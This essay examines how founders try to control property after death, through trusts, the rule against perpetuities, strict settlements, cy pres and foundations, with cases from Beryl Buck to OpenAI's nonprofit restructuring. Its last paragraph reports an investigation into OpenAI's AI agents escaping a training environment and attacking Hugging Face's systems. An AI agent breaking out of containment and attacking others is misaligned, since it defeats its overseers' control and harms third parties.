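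Settlors often add clauses that restrict or reward the beneficiaries themselves. A spendthrift clause stops a beneficiary from selling his future payments and stops most creditors from seizing them before he receives them. A son with gambling debts therefore can't sell thirty years of income for cash today. An incentive clause ties payments to conduct, for example by matching whatever a beneficiary earns or paying a lump sum on graduation. Like any simple reward, it can fail to match what the settlor wanted to encourage. A clause that matched earnings would pay a banker more than a nurse, and would pay nothing to a grandson who left his job to look after his sick mother.

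### The rule against perpetuities

For centuries, English and American courts limited how far into the future a settlor, the person who creates a trust, could control property. *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (Waggoner, 2014) quotes the standard wording of this limit, called the rule against perpetuities, from the Harvard law professor John Chipman Gray. Under the rule, a future interest in property is valid only if it must vest, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the settlor created it. An interest vests when it belongs to a definite person and no longer depends on an uncertain event.

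Suppose a man dies leaving one daughter, who has no children yet, and his will gives a fund to any grandchildren who reach 21. The gift is valid because the daughter was alive when he died, and any child of hers who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of her death. The rule allows extra time for a pregnancy. If the will instead gives the fund to grandchildren who reach 30, the daughter could have a baby and die a year later, 29 years before the child turns 30. Everyone else who was alive when the grandfather died might also be dead by the time she dies. Under the traditional rule, that possibility makes the gift fail immediately, however unlikely it is.

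The rule against perpetuities let a settlor provide for people she might know and for the childhood of the generation after them, which in practice allowed a trust to last about a century. A testator in Texas wanted his estate to accumulate income for 346 years and then provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. *Perpetuities or Tax* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2005) reports that a court struck the plan down in 2004. Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule, but this plan did not qualify as charitable.

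About half the states softened the rule against perpetuities after 1986, mostly by waiting up to 90 years to see whether an interest vested. Many then abolished the limit or extended it so far that it hardly matters. By Waggoner's count in 2014, 19 states and the District of Columbia allowed perpetual trusts, and eight more states allowed trusts to last between 360 and 1,000 years. Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 in May 2025, according to Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota's dynasty trust law in 2025?*. That brings the number of states allowing perpetual trusts or trusts of 360 years or more to at least 28.

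Some of these trusts may be less secure than their settlors think. *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (Horowitz and Sitkoff, 2014) found that the constitutions of nine states prohibit "perpetuities". Five of those states had nevertheless passed laws allowing perpetual trusts, so a court could refuse to uphold them.

### Entails and strict settlements

Long before anyone set up a perpetual trust in South Dakota, English landowners were trying to keep property in the family forever. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) traces the history from a statute of 1285 that made it possible to entail land, so that it passed from each holder to the next heir in the family line. Judges later let holders escape the entail through a procedure called a common recovery, in which the holder arranged to lose a lawsuit over the land and ended up owning it outright.

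Landowners responded with the strict settlement, which was the usual arrangement for large estates from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. The University of Nottingham explains that the landowner held the estate only for his lifetime and could not sell it without the agreement of various heirs and trustees. It usually worked as follows:

1. The father held the land for life, and his eldest son was next in line under an entail.
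2. When the son came of age, he and his father could together break the entail and free the land.
3. Instead, they usually agreed to a new settlement. The son would now hold the land only for his own life, and his eldest son, often not yet born, would be next in line.

A son who wanted an income before his father died had a good reason to agree to a new settlement. An estate could stay intact for centuries this way, although no single settlement had to last much longer than two lifetimes. Each heir bound the next, rather than the founder binding them all, so the arrangement lasted only as long as every generation wanted to continue it.

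Families that regretted a settlement could ask Parliament for a private Act to release them. *Making Property Productive* (Bogart and Richardson, 2009) reports that between 1660 and 1830 Parliament passed thousands of Acts that let families sell, mortgage, lease, exchange or improve land when they otherwise could not have. Parliament passed more than 700 such Acts between 1800 and 1850, according to UK Parliament's *Great estates*. The Settled Land Act of 1882 then gave landowners in general the freedom to sell.

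The class that most wanted to tie up land was also best placed to free it through the early Acts. *"To destroy the settlement of estate"?* (2019) examines a random sample of 65 Acts from 1660 to 1702 and finds that the main beneficiaries were members of Parliament and their families. It also finds that landholders increasingly used the Acts to break strict settlements after the revolution of 1688.

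These figures don't show what share of settled estates were ever released from their terms. A family that never applied to Parliament may have been content with its settlement or unable to afford an Act. The settlements failed partly because later owners faced circumstances the settlors had not foreseen and could persuade Parliament to help. Lack of legal skill was not the cause, since some of the best lawyers in England had worked on the settlements for generations.

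### Instructions that outlive their use

Dead-hand control is control over property by the instructions of someone who has died. According to David Horton's 2023 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the law professors Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Weisbord argue that the more precisely someone who sets up a trust tries to manage the future, the less likely she is to achieve what she wants, because precise terms go out of date sooner. For example, a trust that must pay a beneficiary a fixed income may later make him ineligible for public health insurance when he falls seriously ill.

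Another of Horton's examples is a settlor who forbids the trustee to sell shares in a company that later collapses. Suppose a woman sets up a trust with $10 million of shares in her family's department stores. She orders the trustee never to sell them and to pay the dividends to her descendants. At first the shares pay $300,000 a year. Thirty years later, shoppers have moved online, the shares are worth $1 million, and the dividends have stopped. If the trustee had sold half the shares at the start and put the money into something that kept its value, the trust would have $5.5 million.

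Whether the ban has defeated her goal depends on why she imposed it. She may have thought the stores were the safest way to support her family, in which case she would now want the trustee to sell. Or she may have wanted her family to own the stores for as long as they stayed open, and would think a sale worse than the loss. The instruction "never sell" is precise, but it fits both reasons equally well, so the trustee cannot tell from it whether she would now want him to sell.

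The more instructions a trust contains, the more likely it is that at least one will become unworkable. If each instruction has a 1% chance per year of becoming unworkable, independently of the others, the chance that all k instructions are still workable after t years is 0.99^(kt).

| Number of instructions | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
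| 5 | 28% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

The 1% figure is illustrative. The table probably overstates the risk for long documents, because a single event such as a new tax law can make several instructions obsolete at once. One outdated instruction need not ruin a trust, but it may force someone to go to court or rewrite the document, which gives them an opportunity to change other things.

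Different instructions also go out of date for different reasons. In *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, Hirsch and Wang (1992) distinguish between control over how people use property, how a trustee invests it and who receives it. They criticise the rule against perpetuities for applying the same time limit to all three. A ban on selling shares becomes harmful when markets change, while rules about who inherits depend more on what counts as a family. Waggoner points out that nobody drafting a trust in 1650 could have provided for children born to a surrogate mother, or for adopted children, since England did not authorise adoption until 1926.

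### How people undo a trust

Beneficiaries can ask a court to change a trust's terms or end the trust, but American courts traditionally agree only if every beneficiary consents and doing so would not defeat a material purpose of the settlor. Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, traces this rule to *Claflin v. Claflin*, an 1889 Massachusetts case. A father had left his son money in instalments, the last payable when the son turned 30. The son asked for all of it early. Nobody else had a claim to the money, but the court refused because his father had wanted him to wait.

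Whether a trust can be changed therefore depends largely on what counts as a material purpose. Horton notes that many judges still treat a spendthrift clause as one, even though the drafters of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, tried to loosen the rule. So a standard clause that the settlor hardly noticed may protect the whole trust from change, including instructions that no longer help anyone.

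Getting everyone's consent also becomes harder as a family grows. If each beneficiary were 99% likely to agree, six would all agree 94% of the time, but 112 would do so only 32% of the time and 448 only 1%. Someone would have to consent on behalf of children and the unborn. In a small family, money can buy agreement, as it did for the Murdochs, but paying hundreds of relatives becomes impractical.

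Under the doctrine of equitable deviation, a court can change a trust's terms without everyone's consent if the settlor did not anticipate some change in circumstances and new terms would further the trust's purposes. A trustee stuck with the department-store shares could use this argument if the settlor had wanted to support her family. The argument would be much weaker if she had written that the family should keep the stores at any cost. Waggoner noted in 2014 that no court had yet decided whether the doctrine applies to perpetual trusts.

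Trustees now have an easier method, called decanting. A trustee with the power to distribute the trust's property moves it into a new trust with different terms, usually without asking a court. Waggoner thinks trustees of perpetual trusts are far more likely to decant than to ask a judge for permission.

The family trust of Robert Kraft, owner of the New England Patriots football team, shows how useful this can be. According to Fiduciary Trust's *Adaptable Trusts*, the trust's terms barred Kraft's sons from acting as trustees with power to make payments from their own trusts. The existing trustee wanted to move the money into new trusts that would let them do so. The trust document did not mention decanting, so he asked the highest court in Massachusetts whether his general power to distribute property was broad enough. Kraft and the lawyer who had drafted the trust swore that Kraft had intended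 it to be, and in 2013 the court agreed. By a trust's third century, its creator and drafter will be dead, so a trustee who wants to decant it will not have their testimony.

Decanting can also change which state's law applies. Greenleaf Trust's *Whats Happened to Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes a conference where panellists said that lawyers in Florida and New York frequently use Nevada's decanting law to alter trusts from other states. They asked whether moving a trust to a state with such unusual laws frustrates the settlor's intent. Their evidence was anecdotal, but a settlor who carefully chose New York law might well not have expected her trust to be moved to Nevada.

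Modifying a trust can also bind later generations for longer. Weisbord has written about lawyers who modify old trusts to make them last longer than the law allowed when the settlors created them. According to a review in Jotwell, he argues that courts should not permit this, or let anyone use trust modification doctrines to add beneficiaries whom the original document did not identify. Otherwise, money that a settlor wanted her grandchildren to receive outright could stay in trust for their remote descendants.

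Decanting solves the problem of outdated terms by giving the trustee more power. He must still act loyally and within his authority, but he decides what the settlor would have wanted. He may be right about the department stores, but a different trustee could use the same power to remove the restriction the settlor cared about most.

### A trust with 114,500 beneficiaries

The number of people with a stake in a perpetual trust grows quickly. Waggoner projects this growth for a trust that benefits all of a settlor's living descendants, assuming that each couple has two children, generations are 25 years apart and people live to 75. The settlor starts with two children and four grandchildren. The number of descendants doubles in each generation, even though two children per couple would only keep a population steady, because every descendant has children with someone from outside the family.

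With three generations alive at a time, the number of beneficiaries t years after the settlor's death is

7 × 2^(t/25).

The table adds an illustrative $100 million fund that keeps pace with inflation and spends the rest of its returns. The third column gives the settlor's average genetic relatedness to the youngest generation.

| Years after the settlor's death | Living beneficiaries | Genetic relationship | Equal share of the fund |
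|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 1.6% | $893,000 |
| 150 | 448 | 0.39% | $223,000 |
| 250 | 7,168 | 0.024% | $14,000 |
| 350 | 114,688 | 0.0015% | $872 |

By Waggoner's rounded figures, a trust would have about 450 beneficiaries after 150 years and 114,500 after 350. To keep the value of each person's share constant, the fund would have to grow by about 2.8% a year after inflation, costs and all payments to the family.

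The projection depends heavily on family size. If the grandchildren and their descendants averaged 1.5 children each, there would be about 96 beneficiaries after 150 years and about 2,500 after 350. Waggoner acknowledges that marriages between distant cousins would also slow the growth, while longer lives would increase it. Some trusts let descendants pass their shares outright to their own children, which removes those branches from the trust but gives up its tax advantages. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but even 96 people are too many to learn the settlor's wishes through family conversation.

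Beneficiaries also have less reason to watch the trustee as their number grows. If he wastes $1 million, each of six equal beneficiaries loses about $167,000 and may well hire a lawyer. Each of 448 loses about $2,200 and is better off waiting for another beneficiary to sue. This makes the founder's instructions harder to enforce, because nobody else has the same right to hold the trustee to them.

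Large numbers of beneficiaries can also produce too many lawsuits. Waggoner expects disputes over who qualifies as a beneficiary and how to divide the fund among branches of the family, since each person could gain a lot from a larger share. Beneficiaries may therefore fight over money and neglect the settlor's purpose, because pursuing it brings them no extra income.

Distance between generations also weakens the purpose. As the figures on parents and children suggested, a founder's unusual commitment may hardly be visible in her great-grandchildren, and later descendants have other ancestors to take after. They may even want opposite things. Waggoner gives the example of Samuel Hinckley, who died in 1662. If he had left his fortune in a perpetual trust for his family line, both Barack Obama and George W. Bush would be among its beneficiaries. The trustee could divide money between them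 but would struggle to run a newspaper that reflected the family's values.

The trustee is unlikely to stay the same either. Larger institutions took over more than a dozen trust companies in 2011 alone. A settlor who picks a bank because she admires its managers is choosing only the first of many trustees, and most of the later ones will never have met anyone who knew her.

### How long these trusts are likely to last

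Most modern perpetual trusts are only a few decades old, so nobody has yet seen one last a century. The best available evidence comes from the people who run trusts. For *The Demand for Fiduciary Services* (2017), Hofri-Winogradow surveyed professionals who provide services to private trusts, receiving 409 usable responses from 82 jurisdictions, and conducted 25 interviews in five of those jurisdictions. He found that trusts written to last more than a century are fairly common, especially offshore, but that many are unlikely to survive that long.

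The survey measured professionals' expectations, and those who responded may differ from those who didn't. The result is still informative because trustees who earn fees from long trusts have little reason to underrate them. As with family firms, a trust that ends early hasn't necessarily failed.

Hofri-Winogradow also found that terms excusing the trustee from liability to the beneficiaries have become standard in professionally run trusts. Most settlors neither ask for nor get anything in return for these terms. A settlor can therefore spend months on her instructions and then sign a document that makes them harder to enforce against the trustee.

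The evidence from Scotland is similar. Scotland has no rule against perpetuities, so the English Law Commission asked Scottish lawyers whether their clients set up very long trusts. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff report that the Commission learned in the 1990s that private trusts there lasted about 100 years at most, and usually much less. It heard of only a handful of perpetual trusts, including one from the eighteenth century that had become impossible to run because nobody could be certain who its beneficiaries were.

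### Whether settlors wanted control or lower taxes

Tax is a simpler explanation for thousand-year trusts than an intense desire to control the future. In 1986, Congress introduced a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but it let each person put a certain amount into trust free of that tax. That money and any growth stay exempt for as long as state law lets the trust last. Without such an exemption, a fund taxed at 40% at each of three handovers would keep only about 22% of its value.

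Banks and lawyers soon pressed state legislatures to remove the limits on how long a trust could last. When Delaware abolished its limit for most trust property in 1995, the official summary of the bill said that other states had gained a competitive advantage in attracting trust money.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff tested whether people wanted perpetual trusts before the 1986 tax made them attractive. Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota already allowed such trusts. If settlors had wanted perpetual control for its own sake, these states should have attracted more trust money than similar states. The researchers found no sign of this in banks' reports to federal regulators from 1969 to 1984. After allowing for population and income, Idaho and Wisconsin held about as much trust money as their neighbours, or less.

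The pattern changed after the tax took effect. In an earlier study, the same researchers estimated that abolishing the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion between the tax's enactment and 2003. In total, roughly $100 billion moved to states that had abolished the rule. Only states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere gained noticeably.

This is fairly strong evidence that tax started the boom, but it has gaps. Idaho and Wisconsin taxed trust income, which might have kept settlors away even if they wanted perpetual control. South Dakota did not tax trust income and still saw no obvious gain after abolishing its rule against perpetuities in 1983, but the federal generation-skipping transfer tax came only three years later. Some lawyers may also not have known that perpetual trusts were possible. The cost of setting up a trust far from home is a less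 convincing explanation for the lack of earlier growth, because Delaware was already attracting money from other states in the early 1970s.

Joshua Tate, a law professor, disagrees. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff describe his study of websites on which estate planners promoted perpetual trusts. The planners stressed tax savings but also promised to protect family money from creditors and bad judgement and to encourage heirs to work hard. Tate concluded that some settlors do want to found dynasties. That is plausible, but advertising shows what planners think will sell, and they may mention control because clients feel uneasy about tying up money forever.

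The two views lead to different advice for judges. If a settlor mainly wanted to save tax, letting a court change outdated terms probably gives her what she would have wanted. The law professors Jesse Dukeminier and James Krier favour making trusts easier to change for this reason. Tate warns that this would frustrate settlors who meant their restrictions to last.

The tax explanation removes many apparent counterexamples to the claim that ability and motivation are enough. A settlor who cared only about the tax bill probably got what she wanted, even if her family broke up the perpetual trust after eighty years. The trusts that could count against the claim are those whose settlors had a purpose beyond tax and took expensive advice on how to protect it. Nobody seems to have identified a large group of such trusts and followed them over time. The legal and historical evidence shows why their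 terms are likely to need changing, but not how often the purpose survives the change.

### Writing terms that can change

Settlors can avoid some of these problems by writing less restrictive terms. In Financial Advisor's *The Sea Change in Generational Wealth*, experienced practitioners recommend leaving much to the trustee's discretion and adding a family mission statement to guide him. They consider incentive clauses a poor fit for a perpetual trust. The settlor of the department-store trust could have written that she wanted to support her descendants and hoped the family would keep the stores, but that supporting her descendants should come first if the two conflicted. A trustee reading this thirty years later would know to sell the stores.

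Courts can be flexible and still honor strict instructions. Cooper argues that they should ask whether an investment restriction furthers or frustrates the settlor's own aims. He rejects a reading of the Uniform Trust Code, associated with the law professor John Langbein, that would enforce such restrictions only when they make objective financial sense for the beneficiaries. Many settlors restrict investments for considered reasons, such as keeping a business in the family. Cooper would have courts correct mistakes and allow for changed circumstances, but leave a restriction in place if the settlor understood and accepted its cost to the beneficiaries. He also warns that if courts override such restrictions, settlors will move to states with more favorable laws or stop using trusts.

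His test follows the settlor's purpose more closely than a purely financial test does, but someone still has to work out what that purpose was. A mission statement helps if it specifies which aims matter most. One that merely praises hard work and family unity could be used to justify almost any decision.

Wide discretion also depends on a trustworthy trustee. A settlor can appoint someone, sometimes called a trust director, to instruct the trustee on certain matters. Greenleaf Trust describes panellists who wondered whether some of these directors understood their legal responsibilities or had merely agreed to do the family a favour.

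If a settlor gives precise instructions, they can force an honest trustee to do something she would have hated. Wide discretion avoids this problem but lets a dishonest or indifferent trustee do as he likes. The better choice depends on how far she trusts the first trustee's successors, about whom she knows almost nothing.

A more basic problem for the founder of the town newspaper is that even a well-drafted private trust exists to benefit particular people, and the trustee owes his loyalty to them. If a property developer offers a high price for the paper, selling may leave those people much better off, and the townspeople who would lose their news have no standing to stop the sale. She generally needs a charitable trust if she wants the trust to serve a purpose rather than particular people.

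## Foundations charged with a founder's purpose

A foundation holds money or shares for a purpose and has no owners, so nobody inherits it, sells it or collects its profits. If the founder of the town newspaper gave her shares to a foundation, no relative would gain from selling the paper, and the directors would only have to decide whether a sale served the town. She would then need directors, rather than heirs, who shared her purpose.

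### Who controls an institution without owners

The founder sets out the purpose in a charter. If the purpose is charitable, the charter can bind the foundation indefinitely.

She also appoints the first board, but such boards often choose their own new members. Suppose nine directors each serve nine years, with one leaving every year. After nine years none of the founder's appointees is left, and the board turns over completely about eleven times in a century. Later directors can still read the charter, but once five of the nine prefer a different purpose, they can choose every later director, and the foundation has no shareholders to vote them out.

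Enforcement then depends on a public authority. In the United States this is usually the state attorney general, who represents the public in cases about charities. The people a charity serves generally can't sue. The Uniform Trust Code lets the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but she can't do so after her death. Most attorneys general are elected and have few lawyers for this work, so their interest in a founder's purpose may depend on whether voters care about it.

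### Changing a purpose by cy pres

Cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", is the doctrine that lets a court change a charitable purpose that can no longer sensibly be carried out. The donor who endowed a sanatorium for tuberculosis patients shows how it works:

1. The trustees ask a court for permission to use the money differently. The attorney general can support or oppose them.
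2. They have to show that the purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. Many states now also accept that it has become wasteful. Wards that antibiotics have emptied would probably qualify. A better use for the money would not be enough.
3. The court asks whether the donor had a broader charitable aim, such as helping the sick. If she cared only about this sanatorium, the money could go back to her heirs. Traditionally someone had to show that she had the broader aim, but the Uniform Trust Code assumes it.
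4. The court chooses a new purpose close to the old one. Patients with other lung diseases would be an easy choice, and an art museum would not.

If the purpose still makes sense but the donor's instructions for achieving it don't, a court can instead apply equitable deviation, as it can with a private trust. The two doctrines overlap in practice, because a donor may care as much about how the foundation does its work as about what it achieves.

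### Beryl Buck's oil shares

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left an estate worth about $10 million to help the needy in the county and support other charitable work there. The San Francisco Foundation, which made grants across the Bay Area, was to distribute the income. Most of the estate was stock in a small oil company, which Shell bought in 1979. By the mid-1980s the bequest was worth roughly $400 million.

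Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money elsewhere in the Bay Area, arguing that Buck would have wanted this if she had known how large her gift would become. The county and the attorney general objected. After months of trial in 1986, the foundation gave up and resigned, and the judge refused the change. He held that cy pres does not allow a court to redirect a gift merely because the money would do more good elsewhere. A new foundation in Marin took over, and some of the income went to institutes based in the county but working on wider problems, such as ageing.

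Nobody can be sure what Buck would have wanted. She named Marin County in her will, but she also chose a foundation that served the whole region. The decision followed the wording of her will, which was unusually easy to enforce because anyone could tell whether a grant had gone to Marin.

### The Barnes paintings

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. In 1922 he created a foundation in Merion, outside Philadelphia, to teach people how to look at art. He disliked the city's art establishment. Under his terms, the paintings had to stay exactly where he had hung them, and the foundation could not lend or sell them. He also gave Lincoln University, a historically Black institution, the right to nominate four of the five trustees.

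Barnes died in 1951. He had restricted how the foundation could invest its funds and how many visitors it could admit, and both restrictions kept its income low. By 2002 the foundation had almost run out of money. Three large charities offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved to the centre of Philadelphia and the board grew to fifteen members, with Lincoln nominating a minority of them.

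A county judge, Stanley Ott, approved the plan in December 2004. He treated the location as a means to Barnes's educational purpose and so relied on deviation rather than cy pres. He had concluded that selling land and art from outside the galleries would not raise enough money. The attorney general supported the move. Ott had complained earlier that year that the attorney general's office was backing the foundation's case when it should have been testing it.

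The new galleries opened in 2012 and reproduce Barnes's rooms and his arrangement of the paintings. Far more people can now see the collection, and the teaching continues. But the move looks closer to a betrayal than to sensible adaptation, because Barnes had deliberately kept his collection away from the institutions that now helped to run it. He was rich, clever and extremely determined, yet the precise terms he set helped to bring about the outcome he most wanted to avoid. This often happens when people try to control what is done after their death.

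### The Hershey school

Milton and Catherine Hershey set up a trust in 1909 to run a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania. In 1918 Milton gave it his shares in the chocolate company, then worth about $60 million. The shares eventually earned more than the school could spend, and in 1963 a court let the trustees use $50 million to build a medical school. The Buck trustees had the same problem, but a court refused to let them depart from the terms of their trust.

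By 2002 more than half of the trust's wealth was still in one company. The trust owned about 31% of the equity but had 77% of the votes, through dual-class shares. To spread their risk, the trustees decided to sell, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion for the whole company. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, got a court order blocking the sale, and the trustees backed down.

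The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from share-price movements that stopping the sale cost the trust about $850 million. That money would have gone to a school for poor children, the purpose named in the deed. The public authority had acted forcefully, but mainly for people the trust was not set up to serve. Milton Hershey had also built the town and cared about it, as Fisher's supporters could point out, but he hadn't made it the purpose of the trust.

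### Spending the money by a deadline

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought perpetual foundations became cautious and bureaucratic. In 1928 he required his own fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, after helping build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South.

A deadline for spending all the money reduces the number of handovers. If directors serve nine years each, a 25-year fund has fewer than three complete turnovers, compared with eleven in a century. A deadline also lets the foundation give more each year. If $100 million earns 5% a year after inflation, a foundation can spend $5 million a year forever or about $7.1 million a year for 25 years.

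Even so, the Rosenwald Fund changed direction within its short life. It ended the school-building programme in 1932 and moved towards fellowships, health and race relations, under a president appointed while Rosenwald was alive. The new aims were close enough to Rosenwald's that few people would call the change a betrayal.

Spending down suits a purpose that money can largely achieve within a generation. The newspaper's founder couldn't use it, because her town will still need news after 25 years.

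### Danish foundations that own companies

The strongest evidence that a founder can make an institution last comes from Denmark, where foundations own many companies, including some of the largest. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) describe these foundations in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* as independent nonprofits whose main goal is to preserve a company. The founder irrevocably gives the company's shares to the foundation, and the charter usually commits the foundation to keep them.

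The study followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012. It left out financial companies, very small companies, and foundations for which business was secondary to charity. The researchers compared the 394 with about 50,000 other Danish companies, then separately with large companies and with family companies, meaning those in which a family held at least 5%. The comparison with large companies matters because the foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average, while the other Danish companies had 38.

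The table shows how foundation-owned companies differed from each group after adjusting for size, profitability and industry. The first row shows how much the largest owner's stake varied over the period. The second covers companies that closed or were absorbed by another company.

| Difference at foundation-owned companies | Against all others | Against large companies | Against family companies |
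|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Odds of closing or merging | 36% lower | 58% lower | 29% lower, not significant |
| Top managers leaving per year | 0.070 fewer | 0.077 fewer | 0.027 fewer, weak evidence |

Foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership in every comparison, but the gap was smaller than one might expect from an irrevocable gift. Before adjustments, the largest owner's stake typically varied by 11.6 percentage points at foundation-owned companies and 15.0 at the others.

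Thomsen and colleagues found lower turnover of top managers in foundation-owned companies only after adjusting for the number of managers. Before that adjustment, these companies lost more managers each year, 0.13 compared with 0.07, because they had more of them. The difference in the table applies only to companies that had not just made a loss. In the year after a loss, foundation-owned companies lost about 0.07 more managers than family companies did. A foundation's board may find it easier to dismiss a poor manager than a family does to dismiss a relative.

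The largest differences are in survival. An estimated 30% of foundation-owned companies last more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. This comparison favors foundation-owned companies, though, because a founder typically creates the foundation about 30 years after starting the company, or in a will. Companies that failed before then could not become foundation-owned.

Counting only companies that reached the age of 30 removes part of the bias. By the age of 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80% of the others, or about 1.2% a year against 5.2%. Some bias remains, because a company that passed to a foundation at 50 must have survived until then, and the figures are not adjusted for company size.

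### Why the Danish form may work

A family company can break up because one heir wants cash. The Murdoch children had votes that their father could pay them to give up, but a foundation has no heirs with anything to sell. Low debt helps a company survive a bad year, and foundation-owned companies relied less on debt than others did, perhaps because a foundation has no one who can demand dividends. Their equity averaged 52% of assets, compared with 42% at other companies.

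The goal is also easy to check, because a regulator can look up whether the company is still trading and who owns it. The Danish Business Authority keeps a register of these foundations and supervises them, so the founder doesn't have to rely on the directors' good faith alone. In the earlier model, the regulator would be a checker who repairs a large share of the losses, because this kind of loss is easy to see.

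The study can't separate these explanations from the effect of the kind of founder who chooses a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that founders choose this form when it already suits the company and their own long-term outlook. Founders who give away a fortune to protect a company have probably also run it cautiously. High Danish taxes on private wealth helped the form spread, and low corruption may have helped it work. The form is hard to copy in the United States, where the law imposes heavy penalties on most foundations that control more than 20% of a business.

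Survival is also only part of what many founders want. Large foundation-owned companies scored slightly lower than other large companies on an index of long-term investment, which would disappoint a founder who cared most about invention.

The Danish evidence therefore supports the claim that an able and motivated founder can secure her goal, but only if the goal is something like keeping a company independent. Her ability matters mostly in designing the arrangement so that nobody can profit by ending it and an outsider can notice if someone does. A founder with a vaguer purpose can copy the legal form, but a regulator will find it harder to tell whether her successors have kept to that purpose.

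### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI, the unusually valuable company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a purpose vaguer than most. In its founding announcement, it set the goal of advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.

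The nonprofit's board used that control in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to choose the company's leader, but they couldn't make the staff stay and work for the person they chose.

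In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. After pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped the plan. It proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit in control.

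OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, with Microsoft holding 27% of the company, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26%. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these terms, among others:

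- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI model, even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or in its mission.
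- The attorney general can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense, and senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter.

These terms are much stronger than any the Buck or Barnes trustees faced. The attorneys general also had unusual bargaining power, because OpenAI wanted them not to object to the restructuring. But, as in the Hershey case, a public official had other interests to consider. The terms also cover OpenAI's headquarters, and in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general listed the promise to stay in the state alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

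The memorandum also lets the nonprofit's own board give up the special shares on which its control depends, which a Danish founder would try to prevent. The memorandum entitles the attorney general to notice of certain changes but doesn't give him a veto, so he would have to use his general powers over charities to stop the board.

### Where OpenAI stands in late 2026

Critics doubted from the start that OpenAI's nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did act once, in 2023, and lost, which suggests a slightly different problem. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argues that the new terms give the nonprofit weaker control than it had before, when, at least in theory, profit had no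 influence on its decisions.

Much depends on a foundation's directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the first year, counts eleven people on the OpenAI Foundation's board, nine of whom are also directors of the company. Those nine have to supervise decisions that they also make as company directors. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who is not also a director of the company. The foundation gave Christiano a seat on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

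Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing, which valued its stake, including rights to further shares, at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, though it had started the year with $14 million and had held its new stake for two months. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, about 0.6% of the stake's value, and paid out several hundred million. The foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is not subject to the US rule that makes most private foundations pay out around 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here. Most of its wealth is also in shares rather than cash.

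Even a living, very wealthy founder can fail to get a court to decide whether an organisation has kept its promises. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tried to enforce its original purpose by suing over the move towards profit. He had put in $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that the court dismissed his claim of breach of charitable trust as untimely, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

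Public officials still scrutinize OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general is investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection. These are serious matters, but a company could treat its users well and still abandon its founding purpose.

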